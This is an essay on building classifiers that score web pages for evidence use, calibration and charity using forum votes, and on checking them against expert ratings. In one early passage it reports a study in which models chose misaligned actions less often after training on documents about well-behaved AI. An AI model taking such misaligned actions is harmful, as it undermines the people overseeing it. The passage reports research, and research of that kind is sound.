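# Checking classifiers trained on community votes against expert ratings of reasoning quality

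## What the classifier does and why it needs an outside check

Large language models pick up most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict the next word in trillions of words of text, much of it from the web. Developers train small models called classifiers to score each document, then use the scores to choose which pages go into the training corpus and how often. The score usually stands for general usefulness. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), for instance, uses "quality" to mean only a classifier's prediction that a page will help pretraining. A virtue classifier more narrowly scores a document for evidence use, calibration or charity, habits of good reasoning that some online communities try to reward.

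A classifier needs labelled examples, and community votes are a free alternative to expensive expert labels. Members of a forum that prizes careful argument have already sorted thousands of posts that anyone can download. Their upvotes, karma scores (running totals of votes), accepted answers and deltas (marks that members of the Reddit forum ChangeMyView give to replies that changed their minds) are all community signals, meaning records of members' approval. A classifier trained on these signals might measure good reasoning, or it might measure whatever else members like. The obvious check is to compare its scores with the ratings of trained annotators. Nobody appears to have published the whole procedure for the virtues of good reasoning, so the evidence comes from studies of its parts. Many of those studies tested general text quality, the credibility of news or empathy instead of reasoning,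 so we can only argue by inference that their results apply to it.

Developers can train manners into a model after pretraining, so the case for selecting pretraining text for disposition rests on the claim that habits from pretraining outlast later correction. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothesized mechanism that could explain this, in which a model learns to imitate many kinds of writer because guessing who is writing helps it predict the next word, and later training builds the assistant out of those writers. If so, a corpus with more writers who check their sources gives later training better material. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) argues on similar grounds for a commitment to values from the first word of training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces persistent value differences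 between reward models, which grade a chatbot's answers during later training, to the pretrained models they are built on. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) adds experimental support, reporting that models chose misaligned actions less often after synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems were added to their training data. None of this work selected ordinary web pages for the quality of their reasoning, so it gives a reason to try a virtue filter but leaves open whether one would have any effect.

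### The three virtues

Evidence use is how well a text supports its claims with relevant, checkable evidence and represents that evidence correctly. In an invented argument about a town's new cycle lane, a good passage might read, "The council counted 9,100 shoppers a week before the lane and 8,900 after. The second count fell in a wet month, so I read it as no clear change." A bad one might read, "The council's own figures prove that the lane is killing the high street." Both passages rely on the same counts, and the bad one names its source, so a classifier that rewards any mention of a source would pass it.

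Calibration is the match between a writer's stated confidence and how often the writer is right. "I'd put 70% on shopper numbers recovering by spring" is well calibrated if about seven in ten of the writer's 70% forecasts have come true. "Numbers will recover by spring, no question" is poorly calibrated if the writer is wrong one time in three when certain, but the same flat assertion is well calibrated from someone who is almost never wrong. Judging calibration therefore requires the writer's track record as well as the text, because the text alone shows only expressed certainty, meaning how confident it sounds.

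Charity means stating opposing views accurately and in a strong form before answering them. A charitable comment might say, "The shopkeepers' best point is about deliveries. The plan moves the loading bay eighty metres from the bakery, and I think a timed bay outside the door would answer that." An uncharitable comment might say, "The shopkeepers just hate cyclists."

### From a vote to a filter

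Suppose a forum member, Dana, writes 600 words on the cycle lane. She opens with the shopkeepers' case, links to the council's counts and puts her confidence at about 70%. In a week the post gets 58 upvotes and 6 downvotes.

The classifier's designer needs yes-or-no labels, so she gives a 1 to posts in the top fifth of net votes for their month, gives a 0 to posts in the bottom fifth, and discards the rest. Dana's post gets a 1. This is a weak label, meaning a noisy training label that is easy to get but comes from a source that wasn't designed to measure the target. Members may have voted for the post because it uses the counts carefully, because they cycle, or because they know Dana, and the label is the same in every case. Designers who work with weak labels usually draw on several sources at once, as *Data Consistency for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2022) explains. When those sources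 conflict, the designer can tell that some label is wrong. She gets no such warning if votes are her only source.

Next comes training. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out a common recipe for quality filters, which a virtue filter can borrow. An existing language model converts each document into a list of numbers (384 of them in their experiments). A logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical classifiers, then learns to tell documents in a chosen reference set from an equal number of ordinary web documents. For a new document *x* it returns a score between 0 and 1, and if the classifier is as good as it could possibly be, that score equals

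s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of meeting such a document in the reference set and p_web(x) the probability of meeting it on the ordinary web. A page of a kind three times as common in the reference set as on the web scores 0.75. Nothing in the formula refers to evidence, confidence or fairness. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude from their experiments that the "quality" such a filter captures is closer to similarity of style or subject.

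What the classifier learns therefore depends heavily on the negative examples the designer chooses. She could use random web pages, as in *DataComp-LM* (2024), where top-voted answers from a Reddit forum were among the positive examples. Her classifier could then do well just by recognising forum posts. If she uses unpopular posts from the same forum, as in Dana's case, that shortcut disappears, but the training data then contains no ordinary web pages.

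The developer wants the classifier to score ordinary web pages. One of them explains how to find the cause of a damp cellar. Nobody voted on this page, and it contains no dispute with anyone, so it is unclear what charity would mean there. The classifier still gives it 0.81, perhaps because the page's author hedges, adds links and writes long paragraphs, as popular members of the forum do.

The last step turns the score into a decision. Reflection, an AI company, describes one such rule for general quality in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It ranked English web text by classifier score and divided the ranking into twenty tiers by volume of text. It kept the top nine tiers, repeated the better ones up to about twice, and dropped the rest. Under a rule like this, the damp-cellar page enters training twice if it lands in the top tier and is dropped if it lands in the tenth. *Language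 Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, describes an older, less strict filter that let some low-scoring pages through by chance. In both cases, no person checks the individual decisions. Nobody could at Reflection's scale, because it started with 97 billion web documents after removing exact copies.

### Why predicting votes is not enough

Designers normally test a classifier on held-out data, which here means posts whose votes they left out of training. If the classifier predicts most of those votes correctly, it has learned something real about votes. But the held-out labels have the same defect as the training labels, so reproducing that defect raises the classifier's score.

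Choosing a classifier by its accuracy on held-out votes can favor one that ignores reasoning quality. In an invented example, a designer tests two classifiers on 200 held-out posts, 100 popular and 100 unpopular. Members like long posts, so 80 of the popular posts are long, compared with 20 of the unpopular ones. They like good use of evidence less reliably, so 65 of the popular posts have it, compared with 35 of the unpopular ones. A classifier that only counts words and predicts that long posts are popular is right about 160 posts, or 80%. One that judges evidence use perfectly and predicts that well-supported posts are popular is right about 130, or 65%.

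The same problem occurs outside forums. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses models that American health-care providers use to choose patients for extra care. The models predict what a patient will cost, on the assumption that the costliest patients need the most help. But patients with poor access to care cost less than equally sick patients with good access. In one model, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, fewer than racial disparities in health would lead one to expect. Better cost predictions would not have fixed this, because even a model that predicted every patient's costs exactly could have put the wrong patients first.

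A second gap is that held-out votes all come from the forum, while the damp-cellar page does not. A cue that accompanies careful reasoning among Dana's fellow members, such as a stated percentage, may be unrelated to reasoning quality on a page that sells supplements, and more forum posts will not reveal that.

### Three questions to keep apart

Social scientists distinguish reliability, which is how consistently different raters score the same documents, from validity, which is whether a score measures the quality it is named after. Jacobs and Wallach quote a short version, "can it be repeated?" for reliability and "is it right?" for validity. Any two people who count the words in Dana's post will get the same number, so the count is almost perfectly reliable, but it is still an invalid measure of evidence use. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) compares unreliability to statistical variance and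 invalidity to statistical bias. In practice, averaging over more raters reduces random scatter but doesn't correct an error that all the raters make in the same direction.

With that in hand, the claim that a virtue classifier "works" can mean any of three things, and each needs its own test:

1. Does it predict votes? Held-out forum posts answer this.
2. Does it match expert ratings of the virtue? This takes documents that trained annotators have scored.
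3. Does filtering with it change the trained model as intended? This takes a training ablation, in which developers train otherwise identical models on differently filtered data and compare the results.

People easily treat votes as a measure of reasoning quality, often because votes are the data they have. In a joint post with Brooks and Gordon on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to use evidence to do good, Botas reported that he had language models grade forum posts for reasoning and evidence, and compared the grades with karma, the forum's vote score. He called karma "a flawed stand-in for epistemic quality" and thought the best test might be to have philosophers grade the same posts.

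Reflection warns that a classifier's agreement with human judgments does not necessarily predict how efficiently a model learns from the text the classifier selects. It therefore tested both, and the two tests ranked its classifiers in the same order. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies how to remove unwanted abilities rather than how to select good reasoning, reports that label noise seriously harms filtering, but also that "even bad classifiers can be made into good filters". A classifier that agrees only moderately with experts may therefore still be a useful filter.

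The reverse inference, from a better model to a valid filter, is even weaker. Nait Saada and colleagues found that filtering could raise a model's benchmark scores while making it worse at predicting text from the reference set that defined quality, so the filter must have helped in some way other than by selecting text that resembled that set. A virtue filter could likewise improve a model for reasons unrelated to virtue, such as removing spam. The ablation also needs a valid outcome measure. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) notes that replacing an outcome with a proxy can change the question an experiment answers. For example, a developer who wants to know whether a model weighs evidence honestly would answer a different question by scoring it on a science quiz.

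### What a gold set adds, and what it leaves open

A gold set is a collection of documents that trained annotators have rated to serve as a reference for testing a classifier. Unlike votes, these ratings are made for that purpose. Annotators work from written definitions, without seeing vote counts or author names. They can rate the damp-cellar page, and they can rate each virtue separately, whereas Dana's 58 upvotes combine everything into one count.

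This allows a fair comparison between the classifier and the word counter. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, recommend first measuring how much of a score can be predicted from topic, length and style alone, then testing whether adding the score to those features improves predictions of the human label. When they tried this on a score for gratitude in online comments, topic features alone accounted for 78% of its variation. That figure probably overstates the problem, because they built the topic features from the words in the comments, and a word like "thanks" is itself a fair sign of gratitude. The score did slightly improve predictions of the human labels. Still, if a virtue classifier could not predict the labels in a gold set better than topic and length do, it should not be called a virtue classifier.

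One limit of a gold set is that experts disagree, which caps how closely any classifier can match their ratings. In the standard model of measurement error, the highest possible correlation with a set of ratings is the square root of their reliability. If the averaged expert ratings have a reliability of 0.64, even a classifier that measured the rated quality perfectly would correlate with them at only 0.8.

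More annotators can raise that ceiling, but they can't remove a shared bias, which is an error that community voters and expert annotators make in the same direction. Li and colleagues describe toxicity detectors that agree well with human labels because humans and detectors alike flag African American English as toxic. If Dana's forum and the experts both mistake a fluent, footnoted style for good evidence use, the classifier will learn the mistake from the votes and the gold set won't reveal it. Calibration is also only partly visible on the page, so an annotator can judge whether Dana's 70% suits the evidence she presents, but not how often she turns out to be right. Only a training run, not more ratings, can show what a model will learn from the pages the filter keeps.

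## What votes, karma and deltas measure

A vote count doesn't show why people voted. Platforms tell members what to reward, but their instructions differ enough that an upvote on one site and an accepted answer on another shouldn't count as the same thing in a training set.

### What each site asks members to reward

Reddit hosts many thousands of subreddits, forums that each cover one topic or interest. Registered members can upvote or downvote each post or comment once. Its score is the upvotes minus the downvotes, so Dana's 58 upvotes and 6 downvotes would appear as 52. Reddit asks members in its etiquette guide to upvote whatever contributes to the conversation and not to downvote something merely because they dislike it, but nobody enforces this. Even members who follow the guide could upvote a good joke, because it contributes to the conversation.

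On ChangeMyView, someone posts an opinion that they are willing to reconsider, and other members argue against it. Anyone whose view shifts, even slightly, can reply with a delta and a short explanation of what changed. A delta is more informative than an upvote in that it records a specific effect on a specific reader, and people who already agreed with the comment can't inflate it. But deltas measure persuasion, so a confident falsehood can earn one if the reader has no way to check it. A missing delta is only weak evidence that a reply was poor, since even an excellent reply won't earn one from a poster who was never going to change their mind.

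Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, asks voters whether an answer is useful. The person who asked the question can also mark one answer as accepted, which means that it worked for them. Acceptance comes close to a test of correctness when the asker can try the answer, as with a fix for a crashing program, but an asker usually can't test an explanation of why a medieval dynasty fell. Acceptance also favors early answers, because an asker who gets a working answer within ten minutes may never return to read a better one posted the next day.

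LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, comes closest to asking members to vote for good argument regardless of conclusion. In 2022 it gave comments two votes. One shows whether the member values the comment and wants more people to see it, and counts toward the writer's karma. The other records agreement and doesn't affect karma. The EA Forum adopted the same system two months later. Members don't keep the two votes fully separate. One LessWrong member remarked that, all else equal, agreeing with a comment was a reason to recommend it, and an EA Forum member observed that karma and agreement still usually went together. Both forums introduced the agreement vote for comments only, so the long posts that most resemble web documents had a single score that mixed the two judgments. LessWrong karma also gives more weight to votes from members with more karma.

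No button on any of these sites asks whether a writer's confidence turned out to be justified.

### The ExplainLikeImFive recipe

*DataComp-LM* describes a real use of votes in enough detail to replicate. The team took questions from ExplainLikeImFive, a subreddit where members ask for simple explanations, and joined each to its top-scoring answer, or the longest of them if there was a tie. It kept the combined text only if the question scored at least 0, the answer scored at least 5, and the page had at least three comments. These texts made up half of the 200,000 positive examples. The other half came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses mostly written by language models. The negative examples were 200,000 random documents from web text that had passed only basic filters. The team then trained fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighboring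 words, and kept the top 10% of web documents by classifier score.

The votes have little influence on this classifier. A score of 5 is a low bar on a large subreddit, and because the negatives are random web pages, the classifier can separate the two classes by recognizing forum answers, whether or not they were popular. This would be a serious defect in a virtue classifier, but it hardly mattered to the team, which was looking for well-made question-and-answer text on many topics.

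The filter worked well for selecting training text. On a set of 22 benchmark tasks, where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect, a model with seven billion parameters scored 41.0 after training on the filtered text, compared with 35.7 when the filter's positive examples came from Wikipedia and 37.5 when they came from a mix like the one used for GPT-3. These comparisons changed the source of the positive examples, so measuring what the votes added would require a run with poorly rated ExplainLikeImFive answers in place of the top ones. In another comparison, a model trained on text filtered by a classifier that used only single words scored 40.0, and it's hard to see how such a classifier could detect whether a source supports a claim.

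The team did guard against some shortcuts. When it tried Wikipedia as the positive source, it deleted the headings "See Also" and "References", because at least one of them appears in 90% of articles and would have made those articles easy for the classifier to recognize. On LessWrong or the EA Forum, the equivalent might be the line at the top of many posts that states how confident the author is.

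Decisions like these can have effects well beyond the original forum. IBM reused the same classifier as one of several filters that cut a corpus from 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) to about 10 trillion (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025, *GneissWeb*).

### Exposure, timing and herding

Members can vote only on what they see. Reddit places high-scoring posts above low-scoring ones and orders replies the same way. It shows 200 comments by default, although a popular post can attract thousands. A reply that gets a few votes early stays visible and gets more. A late reply may go unread, so a low score can mean either that members disliked a comment or that hardly anyone read it.

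Herding, the tendency to follow votes already on display, is harder to establish. Highly rated items may go on to collect high ratings simply because they are good, as Taylor (2013) points out in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) therefore cast early votes themselves in a five-month experiment on a news-sharing site, reported in *Social influence bias*. Of 101,281 comments, they randomly gave some an upvote and others a downvote, and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, the next viewer was 32% more likely to upvote a comment that had received a planted upvote, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Planted downvotes attracted further downvotes, but also enough sympathetic upvotes to cancel them out. Readers did not correct for planted upvotes in the same way, as the LessWrong post *Meta* notes when it applies the result to that forum's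 karma.

Taylor adds that at least part of the planted votes' effect came from people changing their judgment, which matters when votes are used as labels. The same groups of users gave a larger share of upvotes, and the team found little sign that the planted votes had drawn in more generous voters.

*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2016) describes a similar experiment on Reddit that had different results. Every two minutes for several months from September 2013, a program found a new post and a new comment and upvoted, downvoted or did nothing to each. It voted either immediately or after a delay of up to an hour, then recorded the final scores four days later. Among about 93,000 posts, an upvote from the program raised the final score by 11% on average and a downvote lowered it by 5%. Among about 96,000 comments (the paper also gives a figure of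 128,316), an upvote made no reliable difference, but a downvote lowered the final score by 37%.

In the earlier experiment, upward pushes lasted and downward ones didn't, but for Reddit comments it was the reverse. The order of comments may explain this. The site in the earlier experiment didn't sort comments by score, so a comment with an unfair downvote stayed in view and readers could correct its score. On Reddit the same comment moves down the page, where fewer people see it and can vote it back up. If that is right, the Reddit figures combine the effects of herding and lost exposure, and so would the real data a designer works with.

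Either effect is large enough to change a comment's label. If the cut-off for a positive example is 40 points, an average 25% lift from one vote that had nothing to do with the comment's text would raise its final score from 36 to 45. Asking members about their motives won't reveal this. Glenski and Weninger mention a survey in which Reddit users said that social influence had little effect on how they voted.

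### Fame, length, agreement and topic

A well-known author's name probably affects votes in the same ways, since readers open the post sooner and expect it to be good. The 2013 experiment offers indirect support, because herding there depended on whether voters were looking at the opinions of friends or of enemies. Reddit leaves less room for personal ties, since more than 99.9% of the comments that Glenski and Weninger checked answered someone the commenter had never replied to before. Such ties can matter more on a small forum where everybody recognizes Dana. Hiding her name from the classifier doesn't solve the problem, since it can still detect her favorite phrases and subjects. One remedy is to compare each post with the same author's other posts, so that a positive label means "good for Dana". Another is to put all of an author's posts in either the training data or the test data, so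 that recognizing the author's style can't raise the test score.

Length is hard to correct for because longer posts partly deserve their extra votes. A writer needs space, for example, to present two traffic counts and explain why the second is doubtful. But voters sometimes prefer short comments. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could predict which Reddit comments members had voted up, then read 150 of the mistakes made by OpenAI's GPT-4o. One recurring mistake was to treat more effort as better and reject short, witty comments that members had liked. A designer who adjusts the labels on the assumption that voters always prefer long posts could make them worse.

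LessWrong's second vote measures agreement with a comment's conclusion, which can distort karma as a measure of reasoning quality. With both numbers, a designer can predict each comment's karma from its agreement score and use the difference between actual and predicted karma as the label. If two comments each have 30 karma, but members mostly agreed with one and mostly disagreed with the other, the unpopular one gets the higher label because people valued it despite its conclusion. However, good evidence persuades people, so some agreement results from good use of evidence, and subtracting agreement removes part of what the designer wanted to keep.

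A post's topic affects who can judge it. *Karma Police*, a post on the EA Forum, theorizes that most voters aren't experts on most subjects, so the posts with the most votes are the ones a typical member can understand and check. Posts about the community or about giving would then get more votes than a specific, valuable criticism that is hard to verify. If so, votes are least reliable for documents with technical evidence, which readers most need help judging.

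### Karma against the Decade Review

*Karma Police* also roughly tests karma against the EA Forum's Decade Review, in which members scored old posts from −9 to +9 for how valuable they had been. It compares the top 150 posts in the review with the top 371 by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, and reports a correlation of 0.47 between the two rankings. If votes cast in a post's first days predict how much members value it years later, they reflect more than members' mood at the time.

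The coefficient is weak evidence, however. More than half of the 150 posts were missing from the karma list, and the calculation gave each of them a rank of 1,000. The coefficient therefore depends heavily on whether a post made the list, and a filler rank of 400 or 2,000 would have changed it. The sample also leaves out posts that had high karma but did badly in the review, which are the overrated posts the test should catch. The writer calls the analysis "mediocre" and invites others to improve on it.

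Even a better calculation would compare two votes by the same community. Members who overrate a fluent style in the first vote will probably overrate it again years later, so the votes can agree because they share a bias. Reviewers also judged how valuable a post had been, not how well it was argued, and a badly argued post can be valuable if it starts a useful debate. At most, the 0.47 suggests that this forum's tastes are fairly stable, and it does not measure how well karma tracks evidence use or charity.

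### What different subreddits value

Tastes that are stable within one community can still differ between communities. Goyal and colleagues collected 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits in five groups (gaming, science, question-and-answer, advice and politics). Within each subreddit, they labelled the top 5% of comments by score as high and drew an equal number of low ones from below the 70th percentile. They trained models to tell the two apart and evaluated them by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random high comment above a random low one. A model that guesses scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

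Their best model reached 0.74 when trained separately on each subreddit and 0.73 when trained on all of them together. That gap is too small to prove much about local values, but a breakdown of what a simpler model relied on shows clearer differences. Polite, supportive and agreeable language was the strongest sign of a popular comment in the advice forums, adding an average of 0.121 to the model's prediction, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming (−0.056), science (−0.048) and politics (−0.029). Talking about oneself raised the prediction in advice (+0.098) and lowered it in science (−0.070). A classifier trained on advice forums could thus score comments as higher quality for warmth and personal stories, while one trained on science forums could score them lower for the same features.

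The researchers put words that express reasoning, cause, certainty and tentativeness into one group. These words counted against comments in politics (−0.037) and science (−0.023), and slightly in favor of them in advice (+0.013). The researchers suggest that heavily analytical language may read as hedging in a debate. Because the group includes both "definitely" and "perhaps", the figures can't show whether voters punished caution or overconfidence. Still, they make it risky to assume that voters in a science forum reward the language of careful thought.

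Politeness is different from charity, though designers may be tempted to use it as a proxy. A score that simply favored non-toxic comments predicted votes slightly worse than chance, at 0.45.

Some evidence favors votes too. In communities with many experts, such as AskHistorians, GPT-4o tended to overrate comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong or missed an important nuance. Members had not rewarded those comments, so votes there may reflect knowledge that a reader can't get from the text alone. AskHistorians also has unusually strict moderators, and the researchers excluded removed comments, so the remaining comments had already been heavily screened by people. AskHistorians is a better model for a virtue classifier's training data than Reddit as a whole, but the comments are from 2016 and 2017, and the finding rests on a reading of a small number of errors.

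Votes depend partly on context outside the comment. When the researchers gave a small language model the message that each comment was answering, its AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.71. A classifier that scores web pages one at a time has no such context, so some of the differences in votes will be noise to it.

### Turning scores into labels

The designer can choose which votes to compare, though she can't change why members voted. Suppose three people reply to Dana. Amir answers after ten minutes and gets 40 points. Bea answers after five hours and gets 22. Chidi answers half an hour after Bea and gets 6.

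With a threshold at 20, Amir and Bea get a 1 and Chidi gets a 0. Thresholds are simple and use a lot of data, but they put replies from busy and quiet threads on the same scale. They also make a classifier's accuracy depend on where the designer sets the threshold. When Goyal and colleagues tightened their definition of a high comment from the top 10% to the top 5% and then the top 1%, the AUROC of their best model rose from 0.70 to 0.74 and then 0.79. Extreme cases are easier to separate, so a rise like this doesn't mean the classifier has become better at judging ordinary comments.

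Pairs within a thread remove some of the problem. The designer records only that Amir beat Bea, Amir beat Chidi and Bea beat Chidi. All three wrote about the same cycle lane for roughly the same audience, so topic can't explain the result. A standard way to learn from such pairs gives each text a score *s* and sets

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every reply about cycle lanes would leave the predictions within that thread unchanged, so the training data doesn't determine how a cycle-lane reply should compare with a page about damp cellars. A filter has to compare pages across topics in this way. Pairs remove the topic bias from the labels, but the designer must trust the model to place different topics on a common scale.

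Amir also had a five-hour head start. Time matching keeps only pairs of replies that arrived close together, which leaves Bea against Chidi. A stricter rule keeps a pair only if the later reply won, since it had less time to gather votes. It would discard all three pairs here, so it needs a very large forum. Neither rule removes the advantage of a famous name or a popular conclusion. The designer could also match on length, but past some point she would discard pairs in which the longer reply won because it had better evidence.

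The ExplainLikeImFive recipe could support such a comparison, since it identifies the top-voted answer in each thread. However, it then discards the other answers and uses random web pages in their place.

### Why random errors do less harm

Weak labels will contain mistakes whichever method the designer picks. What matters most is whether the mistakes depend on the text.

Let η(x) be the probability that a document with text *x* truly has the quality, and suppose that chance flips each label with probability ρ, whatever the text. The probability that the document carries a positive label is then

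ρ + (1 − 2ρ) η(x).

As long as ρ is below one half, the chance of a positive label rises with η(x). If a careful short reply has η = 0.8, a careless long one has η = 0.3, and one label in five is wrong, their chances of a positive label are 0.68 and 0.38. The gap shrinks from 0.5 to 0.3, but the careful reply still has the higher chance. A classifier with enough examples will learn the right order, but it needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as much data as it would with correct labels, or about 2.8 times here.

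If one label in five is still wrong but the errors depend on length, the order of the two replies can reverse. Suppose voters approve 40% of the poor long replies, reject 40% of the good short ones, and label the rest correctly. If good and poor replies are equally common at each length, the overall error rate is still 20%. The careful short reply, which has a 0.8 chance of being good, now has a 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 chance of a positive label. The careless long one, which has a 0.3 chance of being good, has a 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58 chance. Training on more data from the same forum will only make the classifier more confident in this wrong order.

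Most of the contaminants behave like this second case. Length, topic and agreement are visible in the text, and a familiar author can be recognized by style. The effect of posting at a quiet hour is closer to random error. Herding can be either. In the experiments, it amplified a vote that the researchers had assigned by chance. Ordinarily, the first voter has a reason, such as liking the conclusion, and herding amplifies the effect of that reason. Herding may also be stronger for some subjects. MIT News reported positive herding under politics, business, and culture and society, but none under economics or IT. The first few readers might therefore have more influence on the score of a post about the politics of Dana's cycle lane than on one about its economics.

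## Writing a rating guide for evidence use, calibration and charity

Trained annotators can do better than voters only if they know what to look for. A rating guide gives them written definitions, scale points and examples. If they are told only to "rate this page's evidence use from 1 to 10", one annotator may count links while another scores how convincing she found the argument.

Jaidka (2022), in *Developing A Multilabel Corpus for the Quality Assessment of Online Political Talk*, hired 564 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to label tweets sent to members of the US Congress. Four workers answered the same yes-or-no questions about each tweet. One question asked whether the tweet offered a justification, which could be a personal feeling or experience as well as a fact, link or other outside evidence. One of the paper's examples of justification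 is a tweet made up of insults and a bare link, which qualifies under this rule because links count.

Pairs of workers agreed about justification 64.7% of the time. Two workers who said yes at random to the same share of tweets would agree at least half the time, so 64.7% is a small improvement on guessing. Jaidka found that workers had particular trouble with links that the tweet didn't explain.

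It helps to split each virtue into items that each measure one thing. Each item needs a few scale points with descriptions, because annotators can tell "names a source" from "names no source" more easily than a 6 from a 7. It should also state whether annotators may consult only the page, or also the sources it cites or background material on the dispute. Examples work best in pairs that reach opposite conclusions. If the guide shows equally well-supported arguments for and against a cycle lane, annotators are less likely to reward the side they agree with.

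### Pages to which a virtue does not apply

Forum posts usually argue for something, but a web corpus also contains recipes, short stories and bus timetables. Annotators shouldn't mark down a recipe for lacking citations, so they need a "not applicable" option for pages that make no claim of the relevant kind. They also need a separate "can't tell" option for questions that make sense but that they can't answer, perhaps because the source is behind a paywall. A designer would leave the recipe out of the test, but might send the paywalled case to someone with access.

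In most genres, annotators should rate only the claims an author makes in their own voice about the real world. The lasagne recipe is exempt, but if it includes a claim that oregano prevents cancer, annotators should rate evidence use for that sentence. A short story is exempt even if its characters reason badly, though the author's afterword on the history behind it may not be. The page on damp cellars gives advice about causes, so annotators can rate its evidence use and calibration, but charity applies only if there is a real dispute about the diagnosis.

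The designer must not count "not applicable" as a zero or a middling score when adding up the results. In *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled Reddit comments for intellectual humility, the practice of acknowledging the limits of one's own knowledge, and for its opposite, intellectual arrogance. They called a comment neutral if none of their labels applied, as with 229 of the 359 comments. That category mixes comments that didn't call for humility with comments that did but showed none. In one of their neutral examples, the commenter claims, without a source, that election workers left ballots unsupervised in a hotel lobby. Neutral is a reasonable label for the comment's humility, but a rater scoring evidence use should mark it low.

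### Evidence use: presence, relevance and faithfulness

A text can fail to support its claim by offering no evidence, offering evidence that doesn't bear on the claim, or misreporting what its source found. A rating guide with a separate item for each failure lets the designer see which one occurred.

*A Structured Response to Misinformation* (Zhang, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2018) presents credibility indicators for news articles, developed in consultation with several groups of stakeholders. It divides them into content signals, which a rater can judge from the text alone, and context signals, which require outside sources or information about the article. The same division is useful for sorting these items: the presence of evidence is a content signal, while its faithful representation is a context signal, because the rater has to open the source to check it.

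Two members of that team discussed the work at a meeting of the W3C, the web's main standards body, according to its published minutes (W3C, 2018). An Xiao Mina said that they had reviewed 50 articles and compared expert ratings with student ratings. The number of ads on a page didn't seem to correlate with credibility, but the aggressiveness of the ads did. Sandro Hawke proposed that a good indicator needs both agreement among raters and a correlation with credibility. This is a brief spoken account of results about news, but the finding on ad counts suggests that counting links may be a poor way to measure evidence use.

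McKay, Makri and Buchanan (2024), in *[citation needed]* studied the 50 most active threads in each of three subreddits, and their results make link counts look unpromising as a measure of evidence use. Links appeared in 33.1% of posts on DebunkThis, where members test dubious claims, 6.5% on Conspiracy, and 4.7% on ChangeMyView. A classifier that rewarded links would therefore rank Conspiracy slightly above ChangeMyView. But in a sample of the links that the researchers examined, ChangeMyView's news links mostly led to trustworthy articles, while Conspiracy's varied considerably in credibility. The researchers settled their categories by discussion, so there is no figure for how often they would have agreed independently.

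The same sample shows why relevance needs its own item. All seven links to primary evidence, such as original video footage, came from Conspiracy. One was footage of the bombing of the Georgia Guidestones, a stone monument, timestamped 4:33:33 a.m. A poster connected that time to April 3 in the year 33, a proposed date for the crucifixion, to support a theory that the stones had been damaged because they were satanic. Anyone can check the footage, but it isn't evidence for that theory.

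Raters can usually judge relevance from the page by supposing that the evidence is true and asking how much it would support the claim, but sometimes they also need background knowledge. Another Conspiracy poster cited reports of health problems after vaccination to argue that vaccines have more side effects than people admit. The figures came from a real database, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warns that a report in that database doesn't mean the vaccine caused the problem. A rater who didn't know that might give the evidence full marks.

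Faithfulness takes the most work to rate. McKay and colleagues describe a post that linked to a news article about a study of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. The article left out the finding that the risk was extremely low for vaccinated and unvaccinated people alike, and concluded that the danger undermined the case for vaccination. A rater who opened only the article would think the post represented it fairly, and would have to open the study to see the distortion. The guide should specify how far raters trace a post's sources. One workable rule is to check the two sources that matter most to the main claim, and to follow each link one step further if it leads to a report about someone else's research.

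Whether evidence is adequate also depends on the claim. "I waited forty minutes at this clinic" is good evidence about one visit but poor evidence about the health service. Under the guide, raters should accept a described personal observation as support and use the relevance item to address cases where an author draws too broad a conclusion from it.

Another reason designers should record faithfulness separately is that the classifier doesn't open links. It can predict faithfulness only from cues on the page that happen to accompany it, such as careful wording. If a designer averages the three items into one evidence score, she can't tell whether a poor match with the experts means the classifier misread the text or lacked information the experts had.

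### Why a page can't show calibration

A page shows only how certain its writer sounds, so an annotator can easily mistake caution for good calibration. In an invented example, Ewa and Farid each predict whether a council will approve the same ten building plans. Ewa gives every plan a 60% chance and writes, for example, "It's hard to say, but approval is perhaps a little more likely than not". Farid gives every plan 95% and writes "This will go through". The council approves nine of the ten.

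The Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts, is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

B = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Each approval adds 0.4² = 0.16 to Ewa's total and the refusal adds 0.6² = 0.36, so her score is 1.80/10 = 0.18. For Farid, each approval adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and the refusal adds 0.95² = 0.9025, which gives a score of about 0.09.

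When a forecaster gives the same probability f every time, and a share ō of the events happen, the score splits into two parts:

B = (f − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The second part depends only on the events, so it is 0.09 for both. The first part measures miscalibration. It is (0.6 − 0.9)² = 0.09 for Ewa and (0.95 − 0.9)² = 0.0025 for Farid. Ewa's constant hedging has made her much worse calibrated than Farid.

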